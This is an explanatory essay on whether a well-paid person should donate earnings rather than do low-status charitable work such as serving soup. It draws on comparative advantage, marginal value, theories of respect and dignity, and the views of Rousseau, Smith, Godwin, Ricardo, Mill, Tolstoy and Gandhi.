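# Low-status work and the utilitarian case for donating instead: comparative advantage, dignity and hiring others to do it

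## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A lawyer who wants to help hungry people can spend a free hour serving in a soup kitchen. She can also work that hour for $100 and give the money to the kitchen, which can use it to hire someone for five hours at $20 an hour. She gives up an hour either way, but the kitchen gets five hours of labour from the donation instead of one. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. If five hours of kitchen work feed more people than one, and nothing else differs, a utilitarian will say she should work the hour as a lawyer and donate the pay.

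Critics make three complaints about this advice. The first is that it undervalues the work, since feeding the hungry is surely worth more than a fifth of an hour of legal drafting. The second is that it leaves the unpleasant part of helping to other people, who are usually poorer than the lawyer. The third is that it is condescending to those people, because it implies that kitchen work is a waste of anyone with better options.

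The example was already common in economics when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in *Money* (2009). The economist Arnold Kling posed it as a puzzle in a post for Econlib (2011), an economics website. Kling argued that serving soup is probably not what you are relatively best at, so you should work extra hours and donate the earnings. If soup is the best use of the money, the poor can buy it from people for whom the job pays enough to be worth doing. In *Why Do People Volunteer?*, Brown, Meer and Williams (2013) point out that a soup kitchen is unlikely to get $100 worth of service from an hour's work by a consultant who charges $100 an hour. Yet high earners volunteer about as much as low earners. In the American time-use data for 2011 that Brown and colleagues cite, 5.2% of the best-paid quarter of full-time workers over 25 volunteered on the day of the survey, against 4.9%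 of the worst-paid quarter, and volunteers in both groups gave a little over two hours.

### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative you give up when you use time or money one way. The lawyer's hour in the soup kitchen has an opportunity cost of $100 if somebody will pay her for that hour. Several of Kling's readers raised this condition in a comment thread. One, who had been an electrical engineer, an Army Ranger and a teacher, wrote that none of those jobs lets a person ask for more work. For someone in that position, an hour of serving soup replaces an hour of rest, and there is no $100 to donate. Another reader doubted that he would give the extra pay away, and expected to feel less generous after the overtime. Though these are only comments, they identify real conditions: the arithmetic applies to people who can get paid for the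 additional hour and will then donate the money.

People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good, often make such hour-for-hour comparisons. *The Impact you can (and can’t) Make in an Hour*, an essay from within the movement, calls them a trope and objects that they set an unfairly high bar for everything else a person might do with the time.

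Whether the lawyer is very good in a kitchen matters less to the advice than one would expect. Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if they can do more of it than another person in the same time, and a comparative advantage if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* illustrates the difference with the basketball player Michael Jordan, who may, for all anyone knows, be the world's fastest typist. An hour of typing would cost Jordan an hour of basketball earnings, but it costs a secretary only the wage from some other office job. The secretary therefore has the comparative advantage in typing, even if Jordan types faster.

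Suppose that in an hour the lawyer can write 10 letters or cook 40 meals, while the cook can write 1 letter or cook 30 meals.

| | Letters per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one letter | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 10 | 40 | 4 meals | 1/4 of a letter |
| Cook | 1 | 30 | 30 meals | 1/30 of a letter |

The lawyer is faster at both cooking and writing letters, so she has the absolute advantage in both. But she gives up a quarter of a letter for each meal she cooks, while the cook gives up only a thirtieth. The cook therefore has the comparative advantage in meals, and the lawyer has it in letters.

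Suppose each of them works eight hours. If both split the day evenly between the two tasks, the lawyer produces 40 letters and 160 meals and the cook produces 4 letters and 120 meals, for a total of 44 letters and 280 meals. If the cook only cooks, he makes 240 meals. The lawyer can then cook the other 40 in one hour and write 70 letters in the remaining seven. Together they produce 26 more letters and the same number of meals in the same sixteen hours. They could also use the gain to make more food. The lawyer can write all 44 letters in 4.4 hours and cook for the other 3.6, which brings the total to 384 meals, 104 more than before.

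Surprisingly, the slower cook should do most of the cooking. CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives*, part of an economics textbook, gets the same result with two farmers, Greta and Carlos. Greta can produce more apples and more wheat than Carlos. Yet after they specialise and trade, she buys 600 apples from him that she could have grown with less labour than he used, and both end up with more of each crop. David Ricardo had made the same argument about trade between nations.

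The soup-kitchen case applies the same idea, but through money. At $20 an hour, the lawyer's $100 buys five hours of the cook's time, which produces 150 meals, compared with the 40 she would have made herself in an hour. The ratio is a little under four to one, rather than five to one, because she works faster than the cook. She would have to make 150 meals an hour to break even.

### What the gain from specialising leaves open

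The division of the 26 extra letters depends on how many the lawyer gives the cook in exchange for meals. Suppose each wants to keep the number of meals they had under the even split, which was 160 for the lawyer and 120 for the cook. The cook has made 240 meals, so he can trade 120. He had 4 letters before and will not accept fewer. The lawyer has written 70 letters and had 40 before, so she will not give more than 30. Any number from 4 to 30 leaves neither of them worse off, and the arithmetic does not determine which they should choose.

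| Price of 120 meals | Cook ends with | Lawyer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 4 letters, 120 meals | 66 letters, 160 meals |
| 17 letters | 17 letters, 120 meals | 53 letters, 160 meals |
| 30 letters | 30 letters, 120 meals | 40 letters, 160 meals |

The economist James Mill worked through both extremes in 1821, in a passage that Econlib reprints, using trade in corn and cloth between Poland and England. England gets the whole advantage at one price and Poland gets it at another. Mill expected competition to divide it equally. That is optimistic for the lawyer and the cook, because if a dozen cooks want the work and only one lawyer is buying, the cooks will bid the price down towards 4 letters.

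How well the weaker party does in a deal depends on what they can fall back on if they refuse it. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* shows this with Angela, who grows grain, and Bruno, who takes part of the crop. Under forced labour, Angela keeps 15 of 46 bushels. When legislation guarantees her a decent alternative and she can bargain from there, she keeps 32 of the 46. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, so efficiency cannot be the test of fairness.

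CORE Econ then distinguishes two ways of judging an outcome unfair. You can judge it by how unequal the division is, or by how the division came about, meaning whether anyone used force and whether people had an equal chance of ending up on the better side. The letters-and-meals example leaves out how the division came about. It takes as given that one person writes ten letters an hour and the other writes one, and leaves out whether the cook ever had a chance at law school.

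People can gain from unpleasant paid work and still be paid unfairly, so it is not enough to defend hiring them, as is common, by saying that they would not take the job unless they gained from it. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a similar point about globalisation in The American Prospect in 2002, drawing on John Nash's work on bargaining. When people gain by cooperating, there are usually many possible arrangements that are better for everyone than no cooperation, so we still have to ask which of them is fair. Sen pointed out that we can show a sexist household treats women unfairly without proving that women would be better off without families. In the same way, $20 an hour is not shown to be a fair wage just because it beats the cook's next-best offer.

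Sen's argument is a reason not to be complacent about the cook's pay, but it gives the lawyer little reason to serve the soup herself. If she does, the cook loses $100 in wages, and whatever was unfair about the cook's options remains. A critic who thinks she should do the work in person needs another argument.

The table also doesn't show who deserves credit. Even the economist Friedrich Hayek, one of the twentieth century's best-known defenders of free markets, argues in *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter from 1960, that the value of a person's services to others has no necessary connection with merit, by which he means whatever makes conduct deserve praise. He argues that people don't control whether their talents are common or rare, and that a free society does not and should not pay people according to how praiseworthy they are. If he is right, the gap between $100 and $20 doesn't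 show which of the two people is more admirable.

### Marginal and total value

The complaint that the advice undervalues kitchen work conflates total value and marginal value, which economists distinguish. The total value of a kind of work is the value of having all of it rather than none. Its marginal value is what one more worker or one more hour adds.

The standard illustration comes from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*: "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing," whereas a diamond has hardly any use and will buy a great deal. Textbooks since Paul Samuelson's of 1948 have presented this as a paradox that baffled Smith. Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the diamond water paradox* (2013) reports the historian Michael White's finding that Smith did not consider it a paradox, and quotes later passages in which Smith ties the price of precious stones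 to their scarcity.

The political scientist Steven Rhoads gives the modern explanation in an entry for Econlib: the first water a household gets each month is enormously valuable, and the last is worth very little. We would all give up diamonds before water, but almost everyone would choose one more diamond over one more bucket of water. Both preferences are sensible because the first is about the total value of each good, while the second is about its value at the margin, meaning the value of one more unit.

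In a sidebar to the same entry, the economist David Henderson applies this to wages. Child-care workers probably do more good in total than people who repair air conditioners. Henderson imagines that there are now fewer children and more air conditioners, so that equal pay would leave too many child-care workers and too few repairers. Pay for repairs must then rise above pay for child care, even though nobody has decided that repairing air conditioners matters more than caring for children.

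A utilitarian can use this to answer part of the complaint. Someone who tells the lawyer that her hour of serving would add little means one more hour in a kitchen that already has servers, and can still believe that a city without soup kitchens would be much worse. One of Kling's readers reported that a soup-kitchen manager had told a friend that plenty of volunteers want to hand out the portions, but few or none will do the preparation or cleaning up. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but if it is typical, the marginal hour of scrubbing pots is worth a good deal more than the marginal hour of serving, which is worth little, and the dirtiest work would be the most useful for a newcomer to do.

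The answer has limits. The value of one more volunteer or donation changes as people respond to it, so advice that is sound for one lawyer could be bad if every volunteer took it. Also, a market wage reflects what buyers will pay for another hour of work, and people queuing for soup can pay almost nothing. A low wage for feeding them is therefore weak evidence that feeding one more person adds little well-being, which is what utilitarians count.

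### Dignity and esteem

The complaint about contempt is about respect, a word that covers two attitudes the American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes his distinction as widely accepted and fundamental. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding what to do, and letting it limit how you act. The fact may be that she is a judge in her own courtroom, or simply that she is a person. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone because they measure up to a standard, and it comes in degrees.

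Most people believe that everyone deserves equal respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. Both can be true if the equal kind is recognition and the unequal kind is appraisal. Dignity here means the equal standing that recognition respect acknowledges. Esteem means credit for what a person does or does well. (Darwall's appraisal respect is narrower than esteem because it concerns only moral character and conduct, so it excludes admiration for somebody's knife skills.) An employer can think a cook's soup is excellent and still fail to recognize her as an equal, by shouting at her and ignoring what she says. He can also treat her as an equal while thinking the soup is terrible.

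Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, draws the line elsewhere, between hierarchical and egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical notion is the basic one, and that the Enlightenment, and Immanuel Kant above all, changed it decisively. The history of the word "dignity" gives this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English term had no settled use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830 to 1850. Before that it mostly meant rank, so a scullery maid was thought to have very little dignity.

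Kant contrasted dignity with price. Thomas Hobbes had written in 1651 that a man's worth is his price, meaning whatever others would give for the use of his power. Kant allowed that one can put a price on human beings considered as useful animals, but held that a person, as a being capable of moral reasoning, is above any price. On this view $100 and $20 are prices for an hour's work, and comparing them does not rank the two people who do it. Kant thought it wrong to treat someone as though usefulness were their only value, but not to rely on other people's labour, which nobody could avoid. So the charge of contempt has to rest on how the lawyer, or those who advise her, regard the cook, and not merely on the fact that she pays somebody else to cook.

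People can switch between these meanings when they talk about "the dignity of work". Booker T. Washington, the Black American educator, wrote in 1901 that there is "as much dignity in tilling a field as in writing a poem", but he also condemned some work as degrading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* notes the apparent tension between saying that all work has dignity and saying that some work has less of it. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert offers a way to resolve this by separating status dignity, which people have because of their valuable human capacities, from condition dignity, which they enjoy only when others treat them as that status requires. The cook has status dignity whatever her job is like, but her condition dignity depends on her pay, her hours and how the people in the kitchen treat her.

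## Economists and philosophers on paid labour, 1762 to 1848

Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected to paying other people to do one's duties half a century before David Ricardo explained why it can leave everyone with more. In *The Social Contract* (1762), his book on what makes a government legitimate, Rousseau opens the chapter *Deputies or Representatives* by warning that a state is close to ruin once its citizens "would rather serve with their money than with their persons".

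### Rousseau on serving in person

Rousseau had in mind the duties of fighting and attending the assembly. Citizens who would rather stay at home pay soldiers to fight and choose deputies to attend. He says they end up with soldiers who enslave the country and representatives who sell it. He blames commerce, because people give up part of their profits to have time to increase them. The lawyer who keeps drafting contracts and pays for a cook reasons in much the same way, though she gives the profit away. Rousseau claims that citizens in a truly free country "do everything with their own arms and nothing by means of money", and would even pay to do their duties themselves.

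He then goes further, admitting that few people agree with him, and says he thinks enforced labour is less opposed to liberty than taxes. His word for this labour is *corvées*, the unpaid work, often on roads, that peasants owed to a lord or to the crown. A tax is milder by any ordinary measure, since a taxpayer can at least choose how to earn the money, but Rousseau was thinking about what happens to a whole people over time. He argues that those who do the public work gain power over those who only pay for it, and that those who pay stop caring what happens. In a well-run city, he says, everyone rushes to the assembly, while in a badly run one nobody goes because their domestic concerns absorb them.

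The argument about power applies poorly to a soup kitchen, because a hired army can turn on the people who pay it, while a hired cook can do little to the lawyer. Rousseau also says that the people must make the laws in person but can and should leave it to others to carry them out, and cooking is much closer to carrying out a decision than to making one. His worry about caring less applies better, since a person who only sends money may well lose interest in the people it feeds. But this is a psychological claim, and Rousseau's support for it comes from the ancient republics.

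Those republics are also a problem for Rousseau's argument. He admits that Greek citizens could spend their days in the public square because "slaves did their work for them". He asks whether liberty can survive only with the help of slavery and replies, "It may be so", adding that he does not mean slavery is legitimate. So the free citizens who supposedly did everything with their own arms did not cook or clean. Rousseau wanted people to perform the honourable duties in person, so this chapter gives little support to the view that the rich should take a turn at the dirty work.

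### Smith on talent and wages

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith argued that the division of labour had done more than anything else to make work productive. In his example, ten men who split pin-making into separate operations could together make about 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man working alone might not make twenty.

Smith also asked what causes the differences between workers that the example of the lawyer and the cook took as given. He thought natural talents differ much less than we suppose, and that the differences we see in adults are more often an effect of the division of labour than its cause. A philosopher and a street porter were probably very much alike for their first six or eight years, when neither their parents nor their playfellows could have told them apart by ability. Then they went into different occupations, and their abilities diverged until the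 philosopher was too vain to admit any resemblance. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Education* reads this passage as saying that there is no natural difference between people. Smith was a little more cautious, but he clearly attributed most of the difference to habit, custom and education.

If Smith was right, the porter may be bad at philosophy mainly because he has carried loads since he was a boy. It can still be efficient for him to carry loads today, since his past can't be changed. But his comparative advantage then reflects the jobs he has been given, and we can infer very little from it about what he could have become.

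Late in the book Smith is gloomier, writing that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations gains skill in his trade at the expense of his "intellectual, social, and martial virtues". Hunters and shepherds escape this, he argues, because their varied work keeps making them think. In a commercial society the labouring poor, who are most of the population, must end up in this state unless the government acts to prevent it. The division of labour therefore increases the output of pins but harms the workers with the dullest jobs, and the output figures do not include that harm.

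One might hope that they get something in return. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of the same book, Smith lists five things that make up for low pay in some jobs and offset high pay in others:

- how agreeable the work is
- how hard and expensive it is to learn
- how steady the employment is
- how much trust it requires
- how likely a person is to succeed in it

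Smith counted cleanliness and reputation as part of a job's agreeableness. A blacksmith, though skilled, seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner earned in eight, because the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. Butchers did a "brutal and an odious business" and earned more than workers in most common trades. The public executioner had the most detestable job of all and, for the amount of work he did, the best pay of any common trade. Honour was a large part of the reward in the honourable professions, so Smith thought they paid less in money than one would expect. On this theory, a job that brings no esteem should pay more.

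He gave rough figures, all compared with the wages of common labour.

| Occupation | Pay relative to common labour | Smith's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Masons and bricklayers | 1.5 to 2 times | Frost, bad weather and gaps between customers |
| Coal miners at Newcastle | About 2 times | Hardship, disagreeableness and dirt |
| Coal miners in many parts of Scotland | About 3 times | The same |
| London coal-heavers, who unloaded ships | About 4 times | Nearly as dirty as mining, and irregular as well |

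Competition is supposed to keep these premiums at the right level. Smith argued that if coal-heavers earned more than enough to make up for the dirt and the idle days, others would crowd into the trade and push the pay down. If they earned too little, they would presumably leave. Economists now call the extra pay a compensating differential. The theory is convenient for anyone who hires help, because a cleaner's hourly pay would already include compensation for the unpleasantness of the work, and the lawyer would owe the cleaner nothing more for it.

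Smith's argument that disagreeable work earns higher pay depends on workers being able to leave. His Scottish miners are an awkward example, because the law still bound many of them to their pits when he was writing, and Parliament did not fully free them until 1799. Free competition alone can hardly explain their triple pay.

### Godwin's fire

Smith attributed the difference between the philosopher and the porter to their upbringing and did not ask whose life mattered more. William Godwin raised that question in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, in which only Fénelon or his chambermaid can be saved. Godwin says to save Fénelon, because he is about to write *Télémaque*, a novel that will benefit thousands of readers. This holds even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own wife or mother. "What magic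 is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asks, that it should overturn the truth? He adds that the chambermaid herself ought to prefer that Fénelon live. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* accordingly treats the case as one about a duty to die.

Godwin revised the book heavily for its second edition. According to Thomas's biography *William Godwin*, he was dissatisfied with his argument. In later editions the chambermaid became a valet, and the wife or mother became a brother or father. This may have made the example less shocking to readers who thought a man should rescue a woman first, but the valet was still a servant.

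The example became notorious, and the essayist Charles Lamb called it "the famous fire cause". By 1801 Godwin was complaining of a "flood of ribaldry, invective and intolerance" against his work. In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, he replied to several critics, including the clergyman Samuel Parr, the lawyer James Mackintosh and Thomas Malthus, whose *Essay on Population* had appeared three years earlier. Parr had preached that benevolence towards mankind cannot replace the affection and duty we owe to those close to us. Godwin now accepted that love of one's family is a proper motive for caring for them, but he still held that the general good is the test of whether an act is virtuous.

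Parr's complaint was about the mother. To a modern reader the chambermaid seems at least as much of a problem, because Godwin also ranks the worth of the two people. He writes that the archbishop was "of more worth than his chambermaid", as a man is of more worth than a beast, because higher faculties make a more refined happiness possible. Does a utilitarian have to agree with him?

If everyone's well-being counts equally, so does that of Fénelon's future readers, and a utilitarian can hardly avoid concluding that saving him does more good than saving the chambermaid, provided the book will help as many people as Godwin thinks. But this conclusion is only about one rescue. If the manuscript were already with the printer, and the chambermaid were the only person nursing a ward full of sick children, a utilitarian should save her instead, although neither she nor Fénelon would be a better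 or worse person than before. It also matters whether somebody else would have nursed the children or written an equally useful book. Utilitarians rank the results of acts, and those depend on circumstances that have little to do with who the people are.

For the comparison with beasts to work, Godwin must also assume that an educated person's happiness is of a better kind, so that equal amounts of well-being would not count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* makes the related point that, although Godwin judges by consequences, his idea of utility is so bound up with the growth of truth and wisdom that his position looks more like perfectionism, the view that what matters is developing human excellence. A utilitarian who cares only about how well people's lives go can reject both the perfectionism and the talk of greater worth.

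This does not fully answer the objection. If prominent people usually affect more lives, a utilitarian rescuer will save them more often than servants, even if nobody calls servants inferior. A utilitarian can reply that such a policy, if known, would frighten and humiliate many people, which counts against it. But whether that harm always outweighs the extra good is an empirical question, so the reply will not satisfy someone who thinks servants have an equal claim to rescue regardless of how many lives each person affects.

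The lawyer's choice differs from Godwin's because it compares two uses of her own hour, so nobody has to rank her against the cook. The advice to donate therefore does not imply Godwin's view of the chambermaid. Nor did Godwin want chambermaids to do all the scrubbing. In the same book he estimated that the labour of one person in twenty could supply everybody with the necessities of life, and he proposed sharing that labour among the whole community. He thought it would come to about half an hour a day each.

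### Ricardo's "superior man"

Ricardo made his version of the argument for specialising in 1817, in a footnote on why a country with advanced machinery might import corn that it could grow at home with less labour than it would take abroad. He imagines two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by 33% in shoes but only 20% in hats. Ricardo asks whether both would not gain if "the superior man" made only shoes and left the hats to "the inferior man".

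The gain here is small. If both men had been dividing their day evenly between shoes and hats, leaving almost all the hats to the slower man would give them about 5% more shoes and just as many hats. The lawyer's donation does much better because her advantage over the cook is so much larger in legal work than in cooking.

Ricardo's wording is more of a problem than his arithmetic. He begins by calling one man superior "in both employments", which is a fact about output, but by the end of the sentence he calls the two simply the superior man and the inferior man. He probably only meant to save a few words, but this is how credit for what someone makes turns into a judgment of what he is. The argument would work equally well with a faster man and a slower one. If Smith was right about the porter, the slower man might be slower only because nobody taught him to make shoes.

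Ricardo did think the general lesson was moral. In a passage that DBx (2017) reprints in *Quotation of the Day*, on an economics blog, he says that under free commerce the "pursuit of individual advantage is admirably connected with the universal good of the whole". But specialisation increases the quantity of goods, and a utilitarian also needs to know who gets the extra shoes and how badly they needed them, which the footnote does not cover. The hatter gains only if the price of hats is high enough, and how high it must be depends on what else he could do.

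### Mill's reply to Smith

John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, changed his mind about pay for disagreeable work. In the first edition of *The Principles of Political Economy*, in 1848, he agreed with Smith. If pleasant and unpleasant jobs paid the same, he explained, workers would crowd into the pleasant ones until the difference in pay balanced the difference in appeal. For the third edition, in 1852, he replaced that paragraph with an attack on the idea. He wrote that it was "altogether a false view of the state of facts" to present this as the usual relation between pleasant and unpleasant jobs. The most exhausting and repulsive work, he argued, is almost always "paid the worst of all, because performed by those who have no choice".

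Mill accepted Smith's mechanism for jobs of about the same grade, filled by similar people. He thought it would work generally if there were more jobs than workers, since nobody would then do disgusting work for ordinary pay. But when jobs are scarce, workers whom every employer wants can still choose, while the rest have to take what they can get. The most revolting jobs go to people whom every other employer has turned away because they are desperately poor or have no skill or education, and who cannot hold out for higher pay.

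An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse Smith's pattern. Suppose two people would each want an extra $5 an hour to put up with the smell of cleaning drains. One could work in a warehouse for $18 an hour, so she will not clean drains for less than $23. The other can find only odd jobs that bring in $7 an hour, so he will do it for $12. If enough people are in his position, drain-cleaning will pay $12 and the warehouse $18. The $12 includes the full $5 for the smell, but it is low because the man's alternative is so bad. Anyone who used wages to measure burden would wrongly conclude that cleaning drains is the nicer job.

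A wage depends on at least two things, how unpleasant the work is and how little the worker has to fall back on. Comparing wages can show how unpleasant the work is only when the workers have similar alternatives, which is roughly the condition Mill set. He gave no wage figures, so his "almost invariably" is an observation about Victorian Britain with a plausible explanation, and knowing whether the pattern holds in other times and places would require data.

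Wages are no better as a measure of worth, because the causes Mill gives for differences in pay have nothing to do with how much good the work does. His example is a clerk who only copies documents. He says the work is less than a tenth as hard as a bricklayer's labourer's, just as easy to learn, and usually secure for life, so even the same wage would be more than the clerk's exertion justifies. Mill attributes the excess partly to the custom that clerks should dress like better-paid people, and partly to schooling, which was still scarce enough to keep most competitors out. He compared the barriers between grades of labour to "an hereditary distinction of caste", with unskilled labourers following their fathers into unskilled labour, although he thought the barriers were weakening. He believed women's jobs always paid far less than men's jobs of equal skill and disagreeableness, because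 law and custom left women so few occupations that those few were overcrowded.

Mill also argued that when most people in an occupation have another source of income, its pay can fall almost without limit. His examples were cottage spinning, done by families who lived mainly from farming, and literature, where authors with private means had made it nearly impossible to earn a living from books. A lawyer who volunteers in a soup kitchen could likewise lower the pay of anyone who hopes to earn wages there, at least where volunteers and paid staff do the same tasks. Someone who volunteers out of solidarity with low-paid workers may therefore make their position slightly worse.

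Mill's argument does not show that the lawyer should do the cooking herself, since the cook would still lose his wages. But it does change how one should see the five hours of labour that her $100 buys, which are cheap partly because the cook has so little choice. Her donation looks better when the people she hires have fewer options. If the cook could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, her money would buy two hours and 60 meals, which is still more than the 40 she could cook in the time but far fewer than the 150 it buys now.

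## Tolstoy, Gandhi and their critics on doing one's own dirty work, 1886 to 1947

The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy lived on the labour of people who had about as little choice as the workers Mill described. He had inherited a large estate, and servants heated his rooms, washed his clothes and carried away his waste. In *What Shall We Do?* (also translated as *What Then Must We Do?*), which he finished in 1886, he concluded that he ought to do these jobs himself.

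Tolstoy had first tried giving money. In the early 1880s he went round the Moscow slums looking for people to help, but came to think his gifts were a pretence because his money came from the labour of the poor. He compared himself to a man who rides on another's back and will do anything for him except get off. The same complaint may apply to the lawyer's $100. If part of her income comes from paying people too little, part of her donation only returns what she owes. But she still has reason to repay it, and on the earlier figures she would repay more by donating an hour's pay than by working an hour in the kitchen.

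### Tolstoy on the division of labour

Educated Russians who did no physical work could appeal to the division of labour, in which peasants grew the food and writers and scientists supplied knowledge and art in return. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had compared this to the parts of a living body doing different jobs. Tolstoy answered that the existence of a whole population of weavers does not show that anyone ought to weave all their life.

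Tolstoy thought a division of labour was fair only if people wanted the work and paid for it willingly. His example was a farmer who sets up a forge to mend his own plough. A neighbour offers to pay him to mend another, more neighbours follow, and the farmer becomes a blacksmith. If the neighbours stop coming, he goes back to farming. But if he could force them to feed him while he made horseshoes that nobody wanted, he would be taking their labour. Tolstoy believed that most officials, priests, scientists and artists were doing this.

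The educated said they gave "spiritual" food in exchange for the bodily kind. Tolstoy replied that this was not a free exchange, because the peasant had to deliver first and got nothing if the educated failed to deliver. He imagined a workman reversing the terms and refusing to plough or cart away refuse until somebody gave him guidance on how to live, fair laws, books about improving his tools, and some art he could enjoy. Tolstoy's list of what the educated could offer includes spectrum analysis, a survey of the Milky Way, paintings of naked women and satin, and the novels of "L. Tolstoy", none of which he thought the workman could use.

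This is a strong criticism of Russia in the 1880s. Serfdom had ended only in 1861, peasants still owed the state for their land, and their taxes supported many of the officials Tolstoy had in mind. The criticism is harder to apply to the lawyer. Her clients ask for her work and choose to pay for it, so she passes his test. Her exchange with the cook is doubtful, because the cook agrees to the job but may have nowhere better to go. If a free exchange requires both sides to have decent alternatives, much ordinary employment fails the test. But, as with Sen's argument about fair pay, the lawyer would not improve the cook's alternatives by cooking for herself.

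Tolstoy also asked who benefits when the division of labour makes production faster. It yields more pins and printed cotton, but some people must then spend their lives making pinheads. He thought the question was how to make people happy, and a utilitarian has to agree. Adam Smith had already admitted that such work harms the people who do it. Tolstoy did not try to weigh that harm against the benefit of cheap cotton to people who could not otherwise afford a second shirt.

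### The argument from certainty

In *Manual Labour and Intellectual Activity*, a letter from the late 1880s, Tolstoy said the simplest rule of morality is to take as little service as possible from others and give them as much as possible. He argued that this rule leads a sincere person to prefer manual work. A writer needs compositors to set the type for a book, he wrote, and a composer needs an orchestra, but the book or music may be useless or even harmful. He said that binding wounds, cleaning wells and ploughing sick farmers' fields are certain to help, and that a person can do these jobs without burdening anyone.

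The independence is exaggerated, since someone else has to make the plough. The certainty is real enough, but a utilitarian would weigh it against the size of the benefit. The lawyer can cook 40 meals in an hour, or give $100 that buys 150. Even if there is a 50% chance that the kitchen wastes all her money, the donation is still better, because it buys 75 meals on average. Cooking would do more good only if the chance of waste were above about 73%.

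Tolstoy's argument works better as a warning about bias. The person judging how useful novels are is often someone who enjoys writing them and would rather not clean a well. Tolstoy therefore wanted artists and scholars to prove their calling by sacrifice, doing their share of manual work and taking the hours for art out of their rest and sleep. This would show that they were sincere, but not that their work was good. Even a lawyer who works overtime and gives away the pay does fairly well by the standard of sacrifice, because she gives up both rest and money.

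### "How can I use my talents?"

Tolstoy challenges reasoning about comparative advantage most directly at the end of *What Shall We Do?*. He had begun by asking what work he should choose, given his education and talents, to repay the people who had fed him. He came to think the question was false because it assumed that he was a special kind of man and that others needed the work he liked. He decided he should have asked what he could do after wasting his best years on French, the piano and law. His answer was to start with his own stove, water, tea-urn and clothes, then help others in whatever way they wanted.

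This is partly right, since people who ask how to use their talents seldom conclude that they should use them less. But a doctor who repents of her privileges still knows how to set a bone, and her patients would be worse off if she lost that skill. Tolstoy allowed for such cases. He described a commune whose members asked the most educated among them to give evening lectures. The man prepared during the day and enjoyed it until his health suffered, and then the others asked him back to the fields. Tolstoy accepted specialising if other people had directly asked for it and the specialist gave something up to do it.

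Tolstoy also denied that he had lost much by doing manual work. After eight hours of sleep and eight of physical labour he had eight left, and he needed only five for mental work. At that rate, he reckoned, he could have written in fourteen years what had taken him forty. He reported better health, more energy for writing and simpler tastes, such as a new preference for cabbage soup and black bread. To people who said that one man's labour was a drop in the sea, he replied that he now contributed more work himself and used less of other people's.

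If the lawyer could expect the same, she would lose very little by spending an hour scrubbing. But the only evidence is Tolstoy's account of himself. He had written *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina* before he adopted this way of living, and he could give it up whenever he liked. Living simply doesn't require manual work either, since the lawyer could eat cabbage soup, keep her job and donate the money she saves.

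Tolstoy was free to stop doing physical labour, which also affects how far his praise of it applies to others. He claimed that when a master sends a clerk back to being a peasant, people think the clerk has been punished, but the clerk has really benefited greatly. Tolstoy did not ask a clerk about this, and one whose parents had gone hungry on the land might have disagreed.

### Ruskin, Gandhi and the barber

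In 1904, when Mohandas Gandhi was a barrister in South Africa, a friend lent him *Unto This Last*, a book of essays on political economy by the English art critic John Ruskin. In his autobiography, *The Story of My Experiments with Truth*, Gandhi says he took three lessons from it: that the good of the individual is contained in the good of all; that a lawyer's work has the same value as a barber's, because everyone has the same right to earn a living from their work; and that the life worth living is a life of labour, that of the farmer or the craftsman. The wording of these lessons is Gandhi's, and Ruskin's best-known proposal about wages was narrower, that each kind of work should have a fixed rate of pay whoever did it.

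The reason given for the second lesson, an equal right to a living, supports the view that the lawyer and the barber are equals. Most utilitarians would accept that, but an extra hour of work from one of them can still do more good than an extra hour from the other. Gandhi, however, also applied the lesson to pay. He moved his newspaper, *Indian Opinion*, to a farm at Phoenix, near Durban, where the settlers were to grow food, print the paper in their spare time and all draw the same allowance of £3 a month.

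If the lawyer were paid the same $20 an hour as the cook, she ought to serve in the kitchen instead of donating. Her hour's pay would buy an hour of the cook's time, which produces 30 meals, but she could make 40 herself. Donating produces more meals only if she earns more than about $27 an hour. At equal pay, she would still have a comparative advantage in legal work and her clients would still lose by her absence, but she would no longer earn enough to pay for much cooking. The case for donating therefore depends on large differences in pay. This is no objection to donating while those differences exist, but the advice would mostly stop applying in an equal society.

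### Bread labour

Gandhi later developed the third lesson into a doctrine he called bread labour, which holds that all people should earn their food by working with their own bodies. In *Bread-Labour*, he credits the idea to Timofei Bondaref, a Russian peasant whose writing Tolstoy had made known, and also finds it in the Bible and the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture. He adds that millionaires have to exercise to get an appetite, so they might as well do it by producing food. He considered farming ideal, but allowed spinning, carpentry or smithing for people who could not farm.

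Gandhi did not count intellectual work as bread labour. In a 1935 article extracted in *Bread Labour*, he wrote that the body must supply the needs of the body, and that intellectual work is its own reward and people should never demand payment for it. On this view, doctors and lawyers would work for free. It is hard to see why bodily needs should require bodily work. A farmer with an infected leg has a bodily need, which a doctor meets mainly through knowledge.

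In 1925 Gandhi wrote that he would close every kitchen that gave free meals to healthy people, because such charity encouraged idleness and gave donors a false sense of merit. He thought donors should offer work and a meal together. He admitted that this would cost more at first and expected it to be cheaper in the long run, but he gave no figures.

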